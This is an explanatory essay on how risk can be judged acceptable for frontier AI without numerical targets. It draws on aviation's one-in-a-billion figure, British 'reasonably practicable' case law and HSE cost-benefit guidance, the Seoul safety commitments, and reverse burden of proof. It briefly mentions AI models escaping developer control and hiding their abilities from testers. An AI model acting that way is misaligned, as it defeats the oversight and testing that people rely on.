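# Risk-acceptability standards for frontier AI development without numerical targets

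## What it means to call a risk acceptable without giving a number

Anyone who regulates a dangerous activity has to decide when it may go ahead. A regulator can set a numerical limit, such as letting a plant operate if the chance that it kills someone stays below a certain number in a million per year. A regulator can also set the standard in words. Since 1974, British employers have had a duty to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty includes no probability, and inspectors and courts decide case by case whether an employer did enough.

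Governments now face the same choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier developers are the companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials and developers worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or could escape its developer's control. Nobody has a trusted estimate of how likely any of this is, which makes a rule in words appealing, but it is unclear whether such a rule can constrain what a frontier developer does.

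### Hazard, risk and residual risk

The vocabulary comes from ordinary product safety. *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers know as Guide 51, is a guide for people who draft safety standards, published by the international standards bodies ISO and the IEC. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces the guide's core terms from the 1999 edition. It defines *hazard* (2013) as a "potential source of harm" and *risk* (2013) as a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". A tank of petrol is a hazard even if no one ever strikes a match near it, and the risk depends on how likely a fire is and how many people live next door.

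Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) apply these definitions to AI in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They prefer Guide 51 to the more general ISO 31000, which defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. The choice matters because, under the general definition, a delayed product launch is also a risk, and a company could record it alongside a death.

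They also distinguish inherent risk, the level before safeguards, from residual risk, the level with safeguards in place. The decision to release a model depends on the residual risk.

A risk acceptance criterion is the condition under which a risk counts as low enough to proceed. It can be a number or a phrase. In the standard sequence, an organisation sets its criterion, identifies and analyses the risks, and then compares the result with the criterion. The order matters because a company that writes its criterion after seeing the test results can always write one that it passes.

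### One in a billion

The best-known numerical criterion comes from civil aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, classifies failures by severity and requires more severe failures to be less likely. The worst are catastrophic failures, which the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) defined as those that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The current edition (2024) puts the acceptable average probability of any one such failure at about one in a billion per flight-hour. For a failure that could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, the figure is about one in ten million.

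The figure has a surprisingly homely origin, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British officials certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours. They estimated, roughly, that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so all such faults together should stay below one in ten million. Adding up the probability of every conceivable fault was impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failures and shared the allowance out equally:

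10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was assumed for convenience. The number's later history makes it respectable. The FAA adopted it in 1982 and has kept it because aircraft designed with it, and with a good deal of engineering judgment, have proved acceptably safe in service.

### Criteria in words

Where nobody can do that arithmetic, or legislators would rather not, the criterion comes in words. A few forms recur across industries and legal systems:

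- Reasonably practicable. The duty holder, meaning the person or company on whom the legal duty falls, must take every risk-reducing measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A factory owner who can fit a cheap guard to a press has to fit it, even if the press has never hurt anyone.
- Best available technology. The operator must use the most effective controls that its industry can obtain at a bearable cost. A power station has to install the kind of filter that the cleanest comparable stations already run.
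- Reasonable care. This is the negligence standard, and it turns on what a prudent person would have done in the circumstances. A shopkeeper who leaves a wet floor unmarked all morning may have to compensate the customer who slips on it.
- No "unreasonable risk". Some danger is allowed, but only as much as the product's usefulness and the available alternatives can justify. A carmaker in the United States has to recall cars whose brakes have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents.
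- No worse than what exists. A new system may bring no more risk than the current state of the art. European transport engineers call this GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", and under it a new metro line may not be more dangerous than the lines already running.

These phrases sound similar but set different requirements. An operator can satisfy a best-available-technology rule without knowing how large the remaining risk is, because compliance depends on the equipment. Reasonable care concerns the operator's conduct. An operator who has done everything reasonably practicable may still be running a large risk if the next improvement would cost far too much. Regulators therefore sometimes add an upper limit on risk, above which the activity may not go ahead however much it would cost to reduce the risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation, for example,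 treats a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable.

Judging risk by comparison with what already exists has a different weakness, because what exists can get worse. Frontier developers make a related comparison using marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit co-hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai among the signatories. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories make a reasonable working list of frontier developers, though not all of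 them train models as capable as the leaders'.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. According to the UK Government, the framework would set out when a severe risk, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable", and what the company would do to stay below that threshold. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

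The commitments did not specify how to measure the risk in that last promise, although it sounds like a severe upper limit. A company could define "intolerable" as a probability of mass death, an amount of economic damage, or something a model can do. The company would also choose where to set the limit, with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". Two companies could therefore both keep their word while tolerating very different risks, and an outsider might be unable to tell which tolerated more.

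### Thresholds that stand in for risk

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists model capabilities, training compute, estimates of the probability and severity of harm, the deployment context and the system's autonomy as possible measures. People use the word "threshold" for all of these. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which reports on an expert discussion held by the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute at the 2025 Paris summit, acknowledges that the terms involved have no universally accepted definition.

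A numerical risk threshold sets a maximum likelihood for a given severity of harm, as the aviation figure does. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, counted in the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can forecast that amount before training and measure it easily, so it is useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look. But it is a poor guide to danger, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely in what they can do.

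A capability threshold specifies an ability and the safeguards required if a model has it. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the developer might have to filter the model's answers and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft before release. Ability is more closely related to danger than computation is, and testers can check it more easily than they can estimate a risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that capability thresholds have become the most common form of risk acceptance criterion in frontier AI.

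Yet a capability threshold does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Two developers' models may cross the same threshold, but the residual risk differs if one developer offers its model only through a monitored service and closes the accounts of users who ask about pathogens, while the other lets anyone download the weights. The risk also depends on how many people want to make a pathogen and how many of them have a laboratory, which a capability test does not measure. Ziosi and colleagues make the general point that capability thresholds mostly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect the surrounding conditions that make it more or less likely.

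The same gap appears when the developer chooses safeguards. The threshold determines when the developer must act, but someone still has to decide how much residual risk may remain. For example, the threshold does not settle whether a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests is good enough or whether it must stop 99.9%. If there is an acceptance criterion, it is in the description of what counts as enough.

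### Why no agreed figures exist

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that numerical risk thresholds, which state the probability outright, give the most direct link between a risk and its effect on society, but calls them "currently challenging to implement". The Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, argues that models have too many uses, good and bad, for reliable estimates, whereas aviation regulators could base their limits on empirical data.

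The Forum's members would have to meet any such threshold, so they have an interest in finding it impractical. But the aviation documents support that conclusion more strongly than the Forum's own brief does. To calculate the chance of losing an aircraft, engineers take the failure rates of components, known from years of service, and combine them using a diagram of how one failure leads to another. The calculation leaves out a good deal. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. In 1988 it took the same view of software errors, because nobody can count how many remain after testing, and for complex systems it still relies on disciplined development to limit them. Its current definition of the outside events that engineers must consider excludes sabotage and other intentional acts.

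Catastrophic harm from AI would come largely through these same routes, from software that behaves in ways its makers did not foresee and from people who use it carelessly or to attack others. So the one-in-a-billion figure never covered the kind of risk that worries people about AI. There is also no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and models change quickly enough that evidence from a year ago may not apply to current systems.

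Even with better data, a company that must stay below a stated probability and also produces the estimate has a motive to estimate low. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* lists this among the main problems with thresholds and adds that the underestimate need not be deliberate.

### Standards in words, applied with numbers

The people who apply a standard written in words can still make numerical estimates, as they do in American aviation. The binding regulation there gives no figure for catastrophic failures. It requires that they be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one. A failure is "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it during the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type.

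The one-in-a-billion figure comes from guidance without the force of law, not from the regulation itself, and a manufacturer may propose another way of showing compliance. Meeting the figure is some evidence that a design complies, but the FAA says explicitly that it may not be enough. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculation that it almost never will does not make the design acceptable. The figure is also approximate, so a result up to three times as high can still pass as "on the order of" one in a billion.

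The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability rule because so many different things can lead to an emergency evacuation that nobody can determine how likely a given scenario is. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

Similarly, a frontier developer could estimate how much another month of testing would reduce the chance of serious misuse and weigh that against the cost of the delay, without a law specifying how low that chance must be. The estimate would be rough, perhaps wrong by a factor of ten, but the company's reasoning would be in writing, where a regulator could challenge it.

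### What decides whether words bind

"Extremely improbable" is hardly more precise than "intolerable", yet aircraft makers cannot ignore it, because the FAA will not certify an aircraft until it has accepted the maker's own analysis. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, while companies have to demonstrate that they meet it. In AI they found mostly self-governance under voluntary commitments. Legislators have since begun to change that, but the Seoul commitments still fit that description. Each company decides what level of risk is intolerable and judges for itself whether it has reached that level, and if it continues anyway, it breaks its commitment but not the law.

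Whether a standard without numbers binds a frontier developer therefore depends less on the phrase chosen than on what the standard requires, who must prove compliance, and what happens if the developer does not comply.

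## How the reasonably practicable test works

British law takes the meaning of "reasonably practicable" mainly from a case about a miner's death. Joseph Edwards was walking along an underground road at Marine Colliery, in south Wales, when a large part of the side fell on him. The side contained a "glassy slant", a mass of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and there had been no sign of it.

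The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless it could show that compliance had not been reasonably practicable. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles, 2002) sets out the arguments in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The claimant argued that the Board should have reinforced the whole road with timber supports. The Board replied that nobody could tell where a glassy slant (a hidden defect in the rock) lay, so the same reasoning would oblige it to timber every road in every mine. The trial judge agreed with the Board, but the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him.

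### Risk on one scale, sacrifice on the other

The claimant's lawyers argued that cost was irrelevant and that the court should not even hear evidence about it. The appeal judges did not accept this argument, though one of them, Lord Justice Singleton, seems to have had some sympathy for it.

Lord Justice Asquith wrote that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave a measure out only if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner has to make this comparison before any accident, using what it knows or should know then. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

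The Board had the burden of proof, and it lost because it gave the court almost no evidence to weigh. The road was only 400 yards long, and roughly half of it already had supports, but the Board offered no evidence of what supporting the other half would cost. Tucker pointed out that the Board had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident. He said it could have presented a plan for securing its roads in order of priority and explained why it had not yet reached this one, but it presented no such plan.

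The judges disagreed about which roads to count when weighing the cost of precautions against the risk. Singleton considered only the road where Edwards died. Asquith thought the comparison should cover all the Board's roads, because nobody could predict where a glassy slant would be. Tucker looked mainly at the particular part of the mine but also at the owner's obligations as a whole. The Board preferred the widest view because the total cost sounded impossible. But as the claimant's side pointed out, a court that counts the cost of timbering every road must also count every miner the timber protects. If the roads are alike, widening the comparison increases cost and protection together, so the ratio between them hardly changes.

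The word "reasonably" allows cost to limit the duty. Some British safety statutes have instead required "all practicable" precautions, and in a 1974 case that Gilles quotes, Lord Diplock read such a duty as covering every physically practicable step, however much it cost.

### From the judgment to an inspector's routine

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which applies the phrase "reasonably practicable" to employers generally. HSE tells its inspectors that the courts have given little guidance on the phrase and that *Edwards* is the key case. It treats "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP) and "as low as is reasonably practicable" (ALARP) as the same test. Its guidance, spread over several documents, describes a fairly settled order of decisions.

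A duty holder starts by identifying hazards that could foreseeably hurt someone, including people outside the workplace. Then it assesses the risk to a hypothetical person, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to the plant. HSE expects the assessment to cover the whole system, because a company that examines one hazard or one site at a time can miss the overall risk. It also expects the company to check individual locations, since a measure that would cost too much everywhere may still be reasonable where the danger is high or the work is cheap. Checking each location partly settles the argument about the mine roads.

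The duty holder next lists measures that could reduce the risk and adopts those that count as good practice, meaning the measures that the regulator recognises as the minimum for the hazard. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) states that this minimum applies regardless of the risk estimate. A company can't omit a standard guard just because it calculates that an injury is very unlikely. It may use a different measure if it can show that the alternative works at least as well.

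Good practice may not be enough, so the duty holder has to look for further measures. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, reduced this search to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The order is sensible because an operator that starts with cost tends to list only the measures it already intends to take. The guidance added that an operator will rarely find it can do nothing more short of closing the plant.

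An operator may then reject a further measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* stresses that this differs from ordinary balancing, because the measure goes ahead unless the operator can rule it out. If several options remain, the operator must implement the option or combination that leaves the lowest residual risk. HSE may not accept a much cheaper option that protects people less well.

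### What counts as a cost

Much of the argument over whether a measure is reasonably practicable concerns which costs count. A company can include the costs of installation, training, maintenance and lost production, but must subtract any savings from the measure. It may not include costs that other people would pay.

HSE ignores the duty holder's size and finances, and the viability of the particular project, when judging whether a measure is reasonably practicable. A measure that is reasonably practicable for a profitable company is therefore equally so for a struggling competitor with the same plant.

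HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* does not treat oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform as lost production, because the company can still extract it. The company may count the interest it forgoes and some extra operating costs, but not the full value of the oil. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer that held back a model for another month of testing could count the customers it lost for good, but not sales that came a month later.

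A safety measure can also move risk from one group to another. For example, a factory that pumps fumes out of a workshop gives its workers cleaner air but pollutes the air its neighbours breathe. HSE would subtract the neighbours' added risk from the workers' benefit.

Under this routine, HSE mostly assumes that the activity will go ahead. It can object to a design and ask for a safer one, and it can stop work in some circumstances. But if a business could not achieve its essential purpose with any other design, HSE says it could not reject the design to stop the business from going ahead. It would then ask how to make that design as safe as is reasonably practicable. HSE expects such cases to be rare.

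### Three regions of risk

In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), Lord Reid proposed a limit on risk that ignored cost. A ball hit out of a cricket ground had struck a woman in the road outside her house. Lord Reid thought that the difficulty of preventing such accidents should not matter, and that if a club could not play on a ground "without creating a substantial risk", it should not play there at all. Gilles finds that this view had almost no influence on English judges, who went on weighing risks against costs.

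HSE nevertheless has a limit of this kind in its guidance. It developed the idea for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other hazards at work. The resulting picture has three regions, with these guide figures for the risk of death to an individual:

| Region | Risk of death per year | What HSE looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | A reduction in the risk almost whatever it costs, or an end to the activity |
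| Tolerable if reduced as low as reasonably practicable | Between the other two regions | A demonstration that any further measure would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Relevant and up-to-date good practice |

The boundary for workers is not demanding. A company with 1,000 employees who each faced a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death would expect one death a year. A company well inside this outer limit may still be breaking the law. If a worker's risk is 1 in 5,000 and a cheap guard would halve it, the company has to fit the guard.

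HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society is willing to live with it in return for some benefit, provided that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. HSE states that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", and that not everyone would agree to have the risk imposed on them.

Nuclear regulation uses a similar structure. For a person outside the site, the Office for Nuclear Regulation sets an upper risk level of 1 in 10,000 per year and an objective of 1 in a million per year. For accidents that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year. In other industries, HSE regards a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

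Regulators added these figures as guidance, as the FAA did with its one in a billion, and the statutory duty contains none of them. HSE has proposed numerical criteria only for very limited categories of risk, chiefly those involving deaths, and it wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions rather than to instruct companies. A company whose estimate falls below 1 in a million therefore still owes the duty. The estimate mainly affects how much further analysis an inspector will want to see.

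### What a chemical plant should spend

Cost matters most in the middle region, and the HSE checklist gives a worked example of how to calculate what a company could reasonably spend to eliminate a risk. The example is a chemical plant with an expected life of 25 years and a process that could explode. The chance of an explosion is about 1 in 100,000 per year, and an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340 others.

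HSE assigns a money value to each kind of harm, using 2003 figures. It then multiplies the number of victims by the value, the annual probability and the plant's lifetime. For the deaths, the calculation is:

20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684

The same calculation for the injuries gives the rest of the total:

| Harm | Number of people | Value per person | Expected benefit over 25 years |
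|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

On these values, an explosion would do about £37 million worth of harm. The chance of one happening during the plant's life is about 1 in 4,000, so the expected harm is a little over £9,000.

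The British test can require a measure that costs more than £9,283, because the cost must be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not just larger, to justify rejecting the measure. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any measure above that amount. HSE sets the limit with a disproportion factor, which is the maximum ratio of cost to benefit. It uses a factor of 10 here because the consequences of the explosion would be so severe, and concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend about £93,000.

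The choice of factor can determine whether a company has to adopt a safety measure. Suppose a change to the process would eliminate the risk for £50,000, which is about 5.4 times the benefit. The company could refuse to make the change if the factor were 3, but would have to make it if the factor were 10. A measure that removed only half the risk would have half the benefit, so even with a factor of 10 the company would not have to spend more than about £46,000 on it.

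The factors are rules of thumb used by HSE's specialists. The courts have never said how large a disproportion has to be before it is "gross", and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors took their factors from evidence that HSE gave to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public, and 10 for high ones. The guidance for chemical sites assumed that the factor would start at 1 and grow as the risk approached the intolerable region, but described how it should grow as unclear. In its explosion example, HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, and a company would have to justify using a lower one.

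### How far to trust the answer

The probability estimate deserves at least as much suspicion as the factor. If an explosion were three times as likely as estimated, the benefit would triple and the £50,000 change would cost less than twice its benefit. HSE says that the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has used the most cautious values, HSE does not regard a measure as clearly unreasonable when its cost exceeds the limit by less than that margin. HSE could therefore still doubt that the company was entitled to leave out a £200,000 measure, even though it would cost more than twice the plant's £93,000 limit.

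The example also omits items that a full analysis would include, such as the cost of evacuating the neighbours and of environmental damage. The company would usually have to subtract the damage it avoids to its own plant from the cost of the measure. HSE therefore offers the method only for coarse screening. A cost-benefit analysis cannot on its own show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and it cannot justify an intolerable risk or "evidently poor engineering".

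The arithmetic is a useful check on intuition, including HSE's own. HSE tells new staff in its guide that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is "obviously proportionate", but that is far from obvious without knowing how likely the explosion is. If the chance were the same as in the worked example, 1 in 100,000 per year for 25 years, the benefit of preventing 150 deaths would be about £50,000. The £1 million would be 20 times the benefit, twice the factor that HSE applies to the chemical plant. Including injuries in the same proportion as before would lower the ratio only to about 14. Almost any precaution can seem justified if the accident is severe enough, or excessive if the probability estimate is low enough, and the probability is what people know least about in rare disasters.

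### The Hand formula and the Australian definition

American lawyers know a simpler version of the same comparison. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, expressed the negligence standard as an inequality. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the resulting loss, a precaution is due when:

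B < P × L

In HSE's example, P × L is £9,283 over the life of the plant, so the Hand formula would not require a £50,000 precaution. The British test in effect puts a multiplier on the right-hand side. With a disproportion factor of k, the company has to take the precaution unless:

B > k × P × L

Gilles describes the British approach as putting "a thumb on the scales in favor of safety", but he doubts that this makes much difference in most negligence cases. English judges hardly ever calculate anything. They call a risk "small" or a cost "significant" and decide what is fair, and judges who reason this way will seldom notice whether costs have to exceed benefits slightly or greatly. That seems right for a case about a slippery floor, but when an inspector has the operator's figures for a hazardous plant, a factor of 10 means ten times as much money for safety.

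Australia wrote its version of the test into legislation. Section 18 of the model Work Health and Safety Act, which most Australian jurisdictions have adopted, defines "reasonably practicable" as what could reasonably be done at the time, after weighing all relevant matters. The listed matters are:

- how likely the hazard or risk is to occur
- how much harm might result
- what the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of reducing it
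- whether suitable ways of reducing it are available
- the cost of those measures, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk

The Australian Act says to consider cost only after assessing the risk and the available measures, which is close to the order that HSE recommends. It also includes the gross disproportion test in its text, whereas in Britain the test comes from *Edwards* and does not appear in the 1974 Act. But the Australian definition makes disproportion one of several considerations, so it is a little less strict in form than Asquith's rule.

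The words "ought reasonably to know" are perhaps the most useful part of the legal test for a new technology, because they prevent a company from reducing its duties by declining to investigate. If a competent developer would have tested a model for a dangerous ability, a developer that did not do so could not rely on its ignorance.

### How good practice gives the words content

Few employers do a calculation like the one for the chemical plant, or need to. HSE reports that most of its judgements probably involve comparing what a company does with relevant good practice. A builder who wants to make scaffolding safe looks up the accepted method, and the people who agreed on that method have already considered the cost and the remaining risk. A builder who follows it doesn't have to work this out again, but still has the legal duty.

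HSE defines good practice as the standards it has judged to satisfy the law when properly applied to a relevant case. It chooses them after discussions with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. Much of the practical meaning of "reasonably practicable" is therefore set out in codes and guidance that inspectors can check and that HSE can revise without going back to Parliament.

Companies can rely on government codes of practice, sometimes for a long time. The UK Supreme Court recounts that a 1972 British government code advised that steady noise over an eight-hour day should not exceed 90 decibels. Knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire later sued over hearing loss suffered before 1990 from noise between 85 and 90 decibels. *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd & Ors* (UKSC Blog, 2011) reports that the court found for the employers by three votes to two. According to the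 summary from The National Archives (2011), the majority held that what is "safe" and what is reasonably practicable both depend on the general knowledge and standards of the time. Employers who had complied with the code were not in breach of their duty until certain later dates.

An industry's habits do not have the same status as a recognised code. The classic American authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the east coast in March 1928 when a gale caught them off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Neither tug had a working radio receiver. With one, the captains would have heard the weather warnings and could have taken shelter. The tug owners' best argument was that most of the industry did not supply radios either. Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court, still held them responsible. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent,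 but reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a new and available device, and that courts must decide what care requires.

English judges reached a similar result in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950). A garage mechanic with only one good eye was hammering a bolt when a metal splinter blinded him. His employer had not given him goggles, and mechanics did not customarily wear them. As Gilles recounts, Lord Normand said there could hardly be a custom for one-eyed mechanics, because employers so rarely employed one. The House of Lords found for the mechanic because goggles were cheap and an accident would be much worse for him than for a man with two good eyes.

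HSE follows the same principle when it tells inspectors that a universal practice in an industry is not necessarily good practice. Companies also don't automatically have to match an unusually high standard that a few competitors have adopted. Inspectors should not enforce such a standard until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice.

### When there is little agreed practice

A young industry has few recognised standards to consult. HSE says that the operator of a new technology should follow existing good practice where it applies, and then return to "first principles" by comparing the risk with the sacrifice each further measure would require, as in *Edwards*. A frontier developer could take a good deal from banks and defence contractors, which have long experience of keeping secrets on computers. Much of what they do would also help to protect a model's weights. But nobody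 has comparable experience of checking whether a model is hiding its abilities from its testers.

For measures of the second kind, the developer would have to make the comparison itself, and so would a regulator or a judge. The test is hardest to apply to these measures, and its result is least predictable. HSE expects more rigour as the risk rises, but catastrophic harm from AI is an unlikely event with severe consequences, and HSE notes that the greatest uncertainties generally concern such events.

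Competitors' behaviour would still be useful evidence. If one developer monitors its models for attempts to obtain help with a biological weapon, its rivals will struggle to argue that such monitoring is impossible. They could argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate, but not that they couldn't afford it. If no developer took a cheap and effective precaution, *The T.J. Hooper* suggests that they could not use each other's inaction as a defence.

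The companies would also supply most of the expertise from which good practice develops, since they know the technology best and HSE consults industry. If the regulator endorsed whatever the companies already did, those practices would become the legal minimum. The regulator therefore needs enough technical knowledge of its own to reject inadequate practices.

Whoever wrote a code of practice for frontier AI would have to update it quickly. Employers were still relying on the 1972 noise code to defend claims for hearing damage suffered in the 1980s. HSE says it must keep reviewing what it accepts as good practice, because new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. Factory noise changed slowly enough for a code to last many years, but a code on frontier models could be out of date within months. Until it was revised, a developer could still cite compliance with it as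 a defence.

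## Who has to prove that the risk is low enough

Without an agreed standard, it may be impossible to tell whether a further precaution was worth its cost, and the outcome then depends on which side had to prove it. The National Coal Board lost *Edwards* because it had to prove its case and had no figures. If the claimant had needed to prove that more supports were affordable, the claim would probably have failed for the same reason.

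### Four rules in one phrase

People use "burden of proof" for four different rules, and a law can set each of them separately.

HSE's *Proving the offence*, a guide for its inspectors, calls the duty to produce evidence the evidential burden. The judge decides during the trial whether a party has met it. For example, a man charged with assault who pleads self-defence only has to produce some evidence that he was defending himself. The prosecution must then prove that he was not.

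In a trial, the side with the legal burden must persuade the jury, and it loses the point if the jury remains unconvinced at the end. The standard of proof determines how convinced the jury has to be. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while someone suing for damages only has to show that a claim is more likely true than false, a standard called the balance of probabilities.

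A standard also needs a default for whether an activity may go ahead while evidence is missing. A company can sell a new kind of chair without approval until someone shows that it collapses, but it can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it. Trial lawyers seldom need to think about this default because a trial ends in a verdict, but evidence about a new technology may be missing for years.

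A demand that AI developers "bear the burden of proof" is ambiguous. A developer that must hand over its test results bears some burden, but if the regulator must then prove that the model is dangerous before it can stop the release, the regulator bears the heavier one.

### What the accused must prove in Britain

Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, when someone is prosecuted for failing to do what was reasonably practicable, it is "for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. According to the UK Parliament's record, *Health and safety breaches proof*, the minister, Harold Walker, refused on the grounds that such defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty. An employer who has obeyed the law should therefore be able to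 explain, before anyone prosecutes, why doing more was not reasonably practicable.

The main challenge to section 40 came in *R v Davies* (2002), which the law firm CMS describes in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*. David Davies, who ran a plant hire firm, told a subcontractor that there was no more work and that he could go home, then shouted to another man to bring a JCB digger down to the workshop. The driver reversed with a restricted view behind him, and the digger crushed the subcontractor against a truck. Davies argued that his shout and the digger's flashing lights should have been warning enough. The jury convicted him, and the court fined him £15,000 and ordered him to pay over £22,000 in costs.

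Davies appealed on the ground that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The Court of Appeal accepted that the section made "some inroad" into it. A jury that was unsure whether Davies could have done more would have to convict him, although in an ordinary criminal trial that doubt would acquit him. The court still found the burden justified, necessary and proportionate. The Court of Appeal's later judgment in *R v AH Ltd* (2021) summarises its reasons:

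- Employers choose to enter a regulated activity, usually for profit, and accept its controls when they do.
- The prosecution still has to prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the safety standard was breached.
- The defendant knows what it did to avoid the risk, so it should not find the facts hard to prove.
- If the prosecution had to disprove the defence, the trial would turn to what the inspectors thought the employer should have done. In a complicated case the defendant might have the only relevant expertise.
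- A convicted employer did not face prison.

Lord Justice Tuckey, who gave the judgment, had advanced technology in mind. According to CMS, he thought that in complex cases the authorities might not know what precautions a company had taken, or when, and that the defendant would remain "the only person who really knows".

The point about prison stopped being true in 2008, when Parliament introduced prison sentences of up to two years. Fines have also risen. Green and Moody (2021) report in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* that the average fine per conviction went from £27,000 in 2014/15 to £110,000 about five years later.

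In *AH Ltd*, a care home company and its director tried to reopen the question after scalding bathwater killed a resident. They wanted the same rule as for self-defence, under which the defendant produces some evidence and the prosecution must then disprove the defence. Their lawyers argued that HSE has ample powers to investigate, that both sides in these trials usually call experts anyway, and that prosecutors prove dangerous driving without the law putting the burden of proof on the defendant.

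These arguments are reasonable, but the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. It hardly engaged with the arguments because the House of Lords had already approved *Davies*. They seem stronger for a care home, where any competent engineer can inspect a bath valve, than for a company whose technology only its own staff understand.

### How little the prosecution must show first

The House of Lords gave that approval in *R v Chargot* (2008). As Horlock and Snarr recount in *Proving it in reverse*, Shaun Riley, a Chargot Limited employee, was fatally injured while driving a dumper truck. The company argued that the prosecution had to identify the particular acts or omissions that broke the law.

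The Lords disagreed. Lord Hope reasoned that the Act requires employers to achieve a result, people's safety, and does not prescribe the means. The prosecution has to prove that the employer did not achieve that result, and if someone has been injured at work, he said, "the facts will speak for themselves". The employer then has to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

Lord Hope also explained why this is fair to employers, in a passage reproduced in *Don't mention rights* (2008), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog. The courts had refused to put the full burden of proof on a person who carries drugs without knowing it, but had put it on a trader who sells goods under a false trade mark, because the trader could be expected to check where the goods came from. Lord Hope thought employers were more like the trader, since they have the means to meet their responsibilities.

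The Court of Appeal applied *Chargot* in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009). A nine-year-old boy had leaned through a 16-centimetre gap beside electric gates and pressed the exit button on the inside of the pillar. The gates opened and crushed him. The trial judge dismissed a charge against the small company that had fitted the gates' electrical parts, partly because he thought it could not have foreseen the danger. An industry witness had testified that installers commonly put the button there, and no standard prohibited it.

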